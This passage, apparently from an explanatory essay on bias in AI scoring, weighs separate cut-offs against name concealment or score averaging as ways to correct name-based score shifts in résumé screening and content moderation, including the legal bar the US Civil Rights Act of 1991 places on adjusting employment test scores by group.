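Supporters of separate pass marks can argue that a single mark holds applicants to different standards. If a name takes three points off an applicant's score, a pass mark of 80 requires that applicant to earn 83. Lowering the mark to 77 for that applicant restores the same standard. Unlike retraining, this correction needs no access to the model, and the employer can calculate it from a word swap test.

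In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 is a serious obstacle to adjusting scores by group. It bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed the ban after a dispute over government job tests that ranked applicants within their own racial group. An employer could argue that its adjustment only removes an error, but the text of the ban has no exception for that, and a court may well treat a résumé score as a test result.

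Correcting scores by group also raises ethical objections. The employer has to know or guess each applicant's group, and two people with the same score can get different results because of their groups. Some guesses will be wrong, and some people belong to more than one group. In the freelancer study, Arabic men's names slightly lowered ratings for the best-matched profiles but raised them for some weaker ones, so a uniform correction would have made some errors worse. A new version of the model may also reverse the shift, in which case the old correction would give the group an advantage.

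Separate cut-offs can be used to cancel a measured shift, with the aim of giving the same résumé the same result under any name. Using them to equalise selection rates also compensates for differences in qualifications, which may be a reasonable policy but needs a different justification.

In moderation, a site can set a separate cut-off based on the words in a comment, without knowing who wrote it. The US ban on separate cut-offs in employment tests does not apply to moderation. But commercial services usually raised scores for identity words more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A correction based on the harmless sentences would therefore make hate against the named group easier to miss than the same hate against other groups.

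In hiring, concealing the name or averaging scores over many names is easier to defend than setting separate cut-offs for each group. Either method can remove the name's direct effect while applying the same rule to every applicant, and the employer doesn't have to decide which group anyone belongs to.
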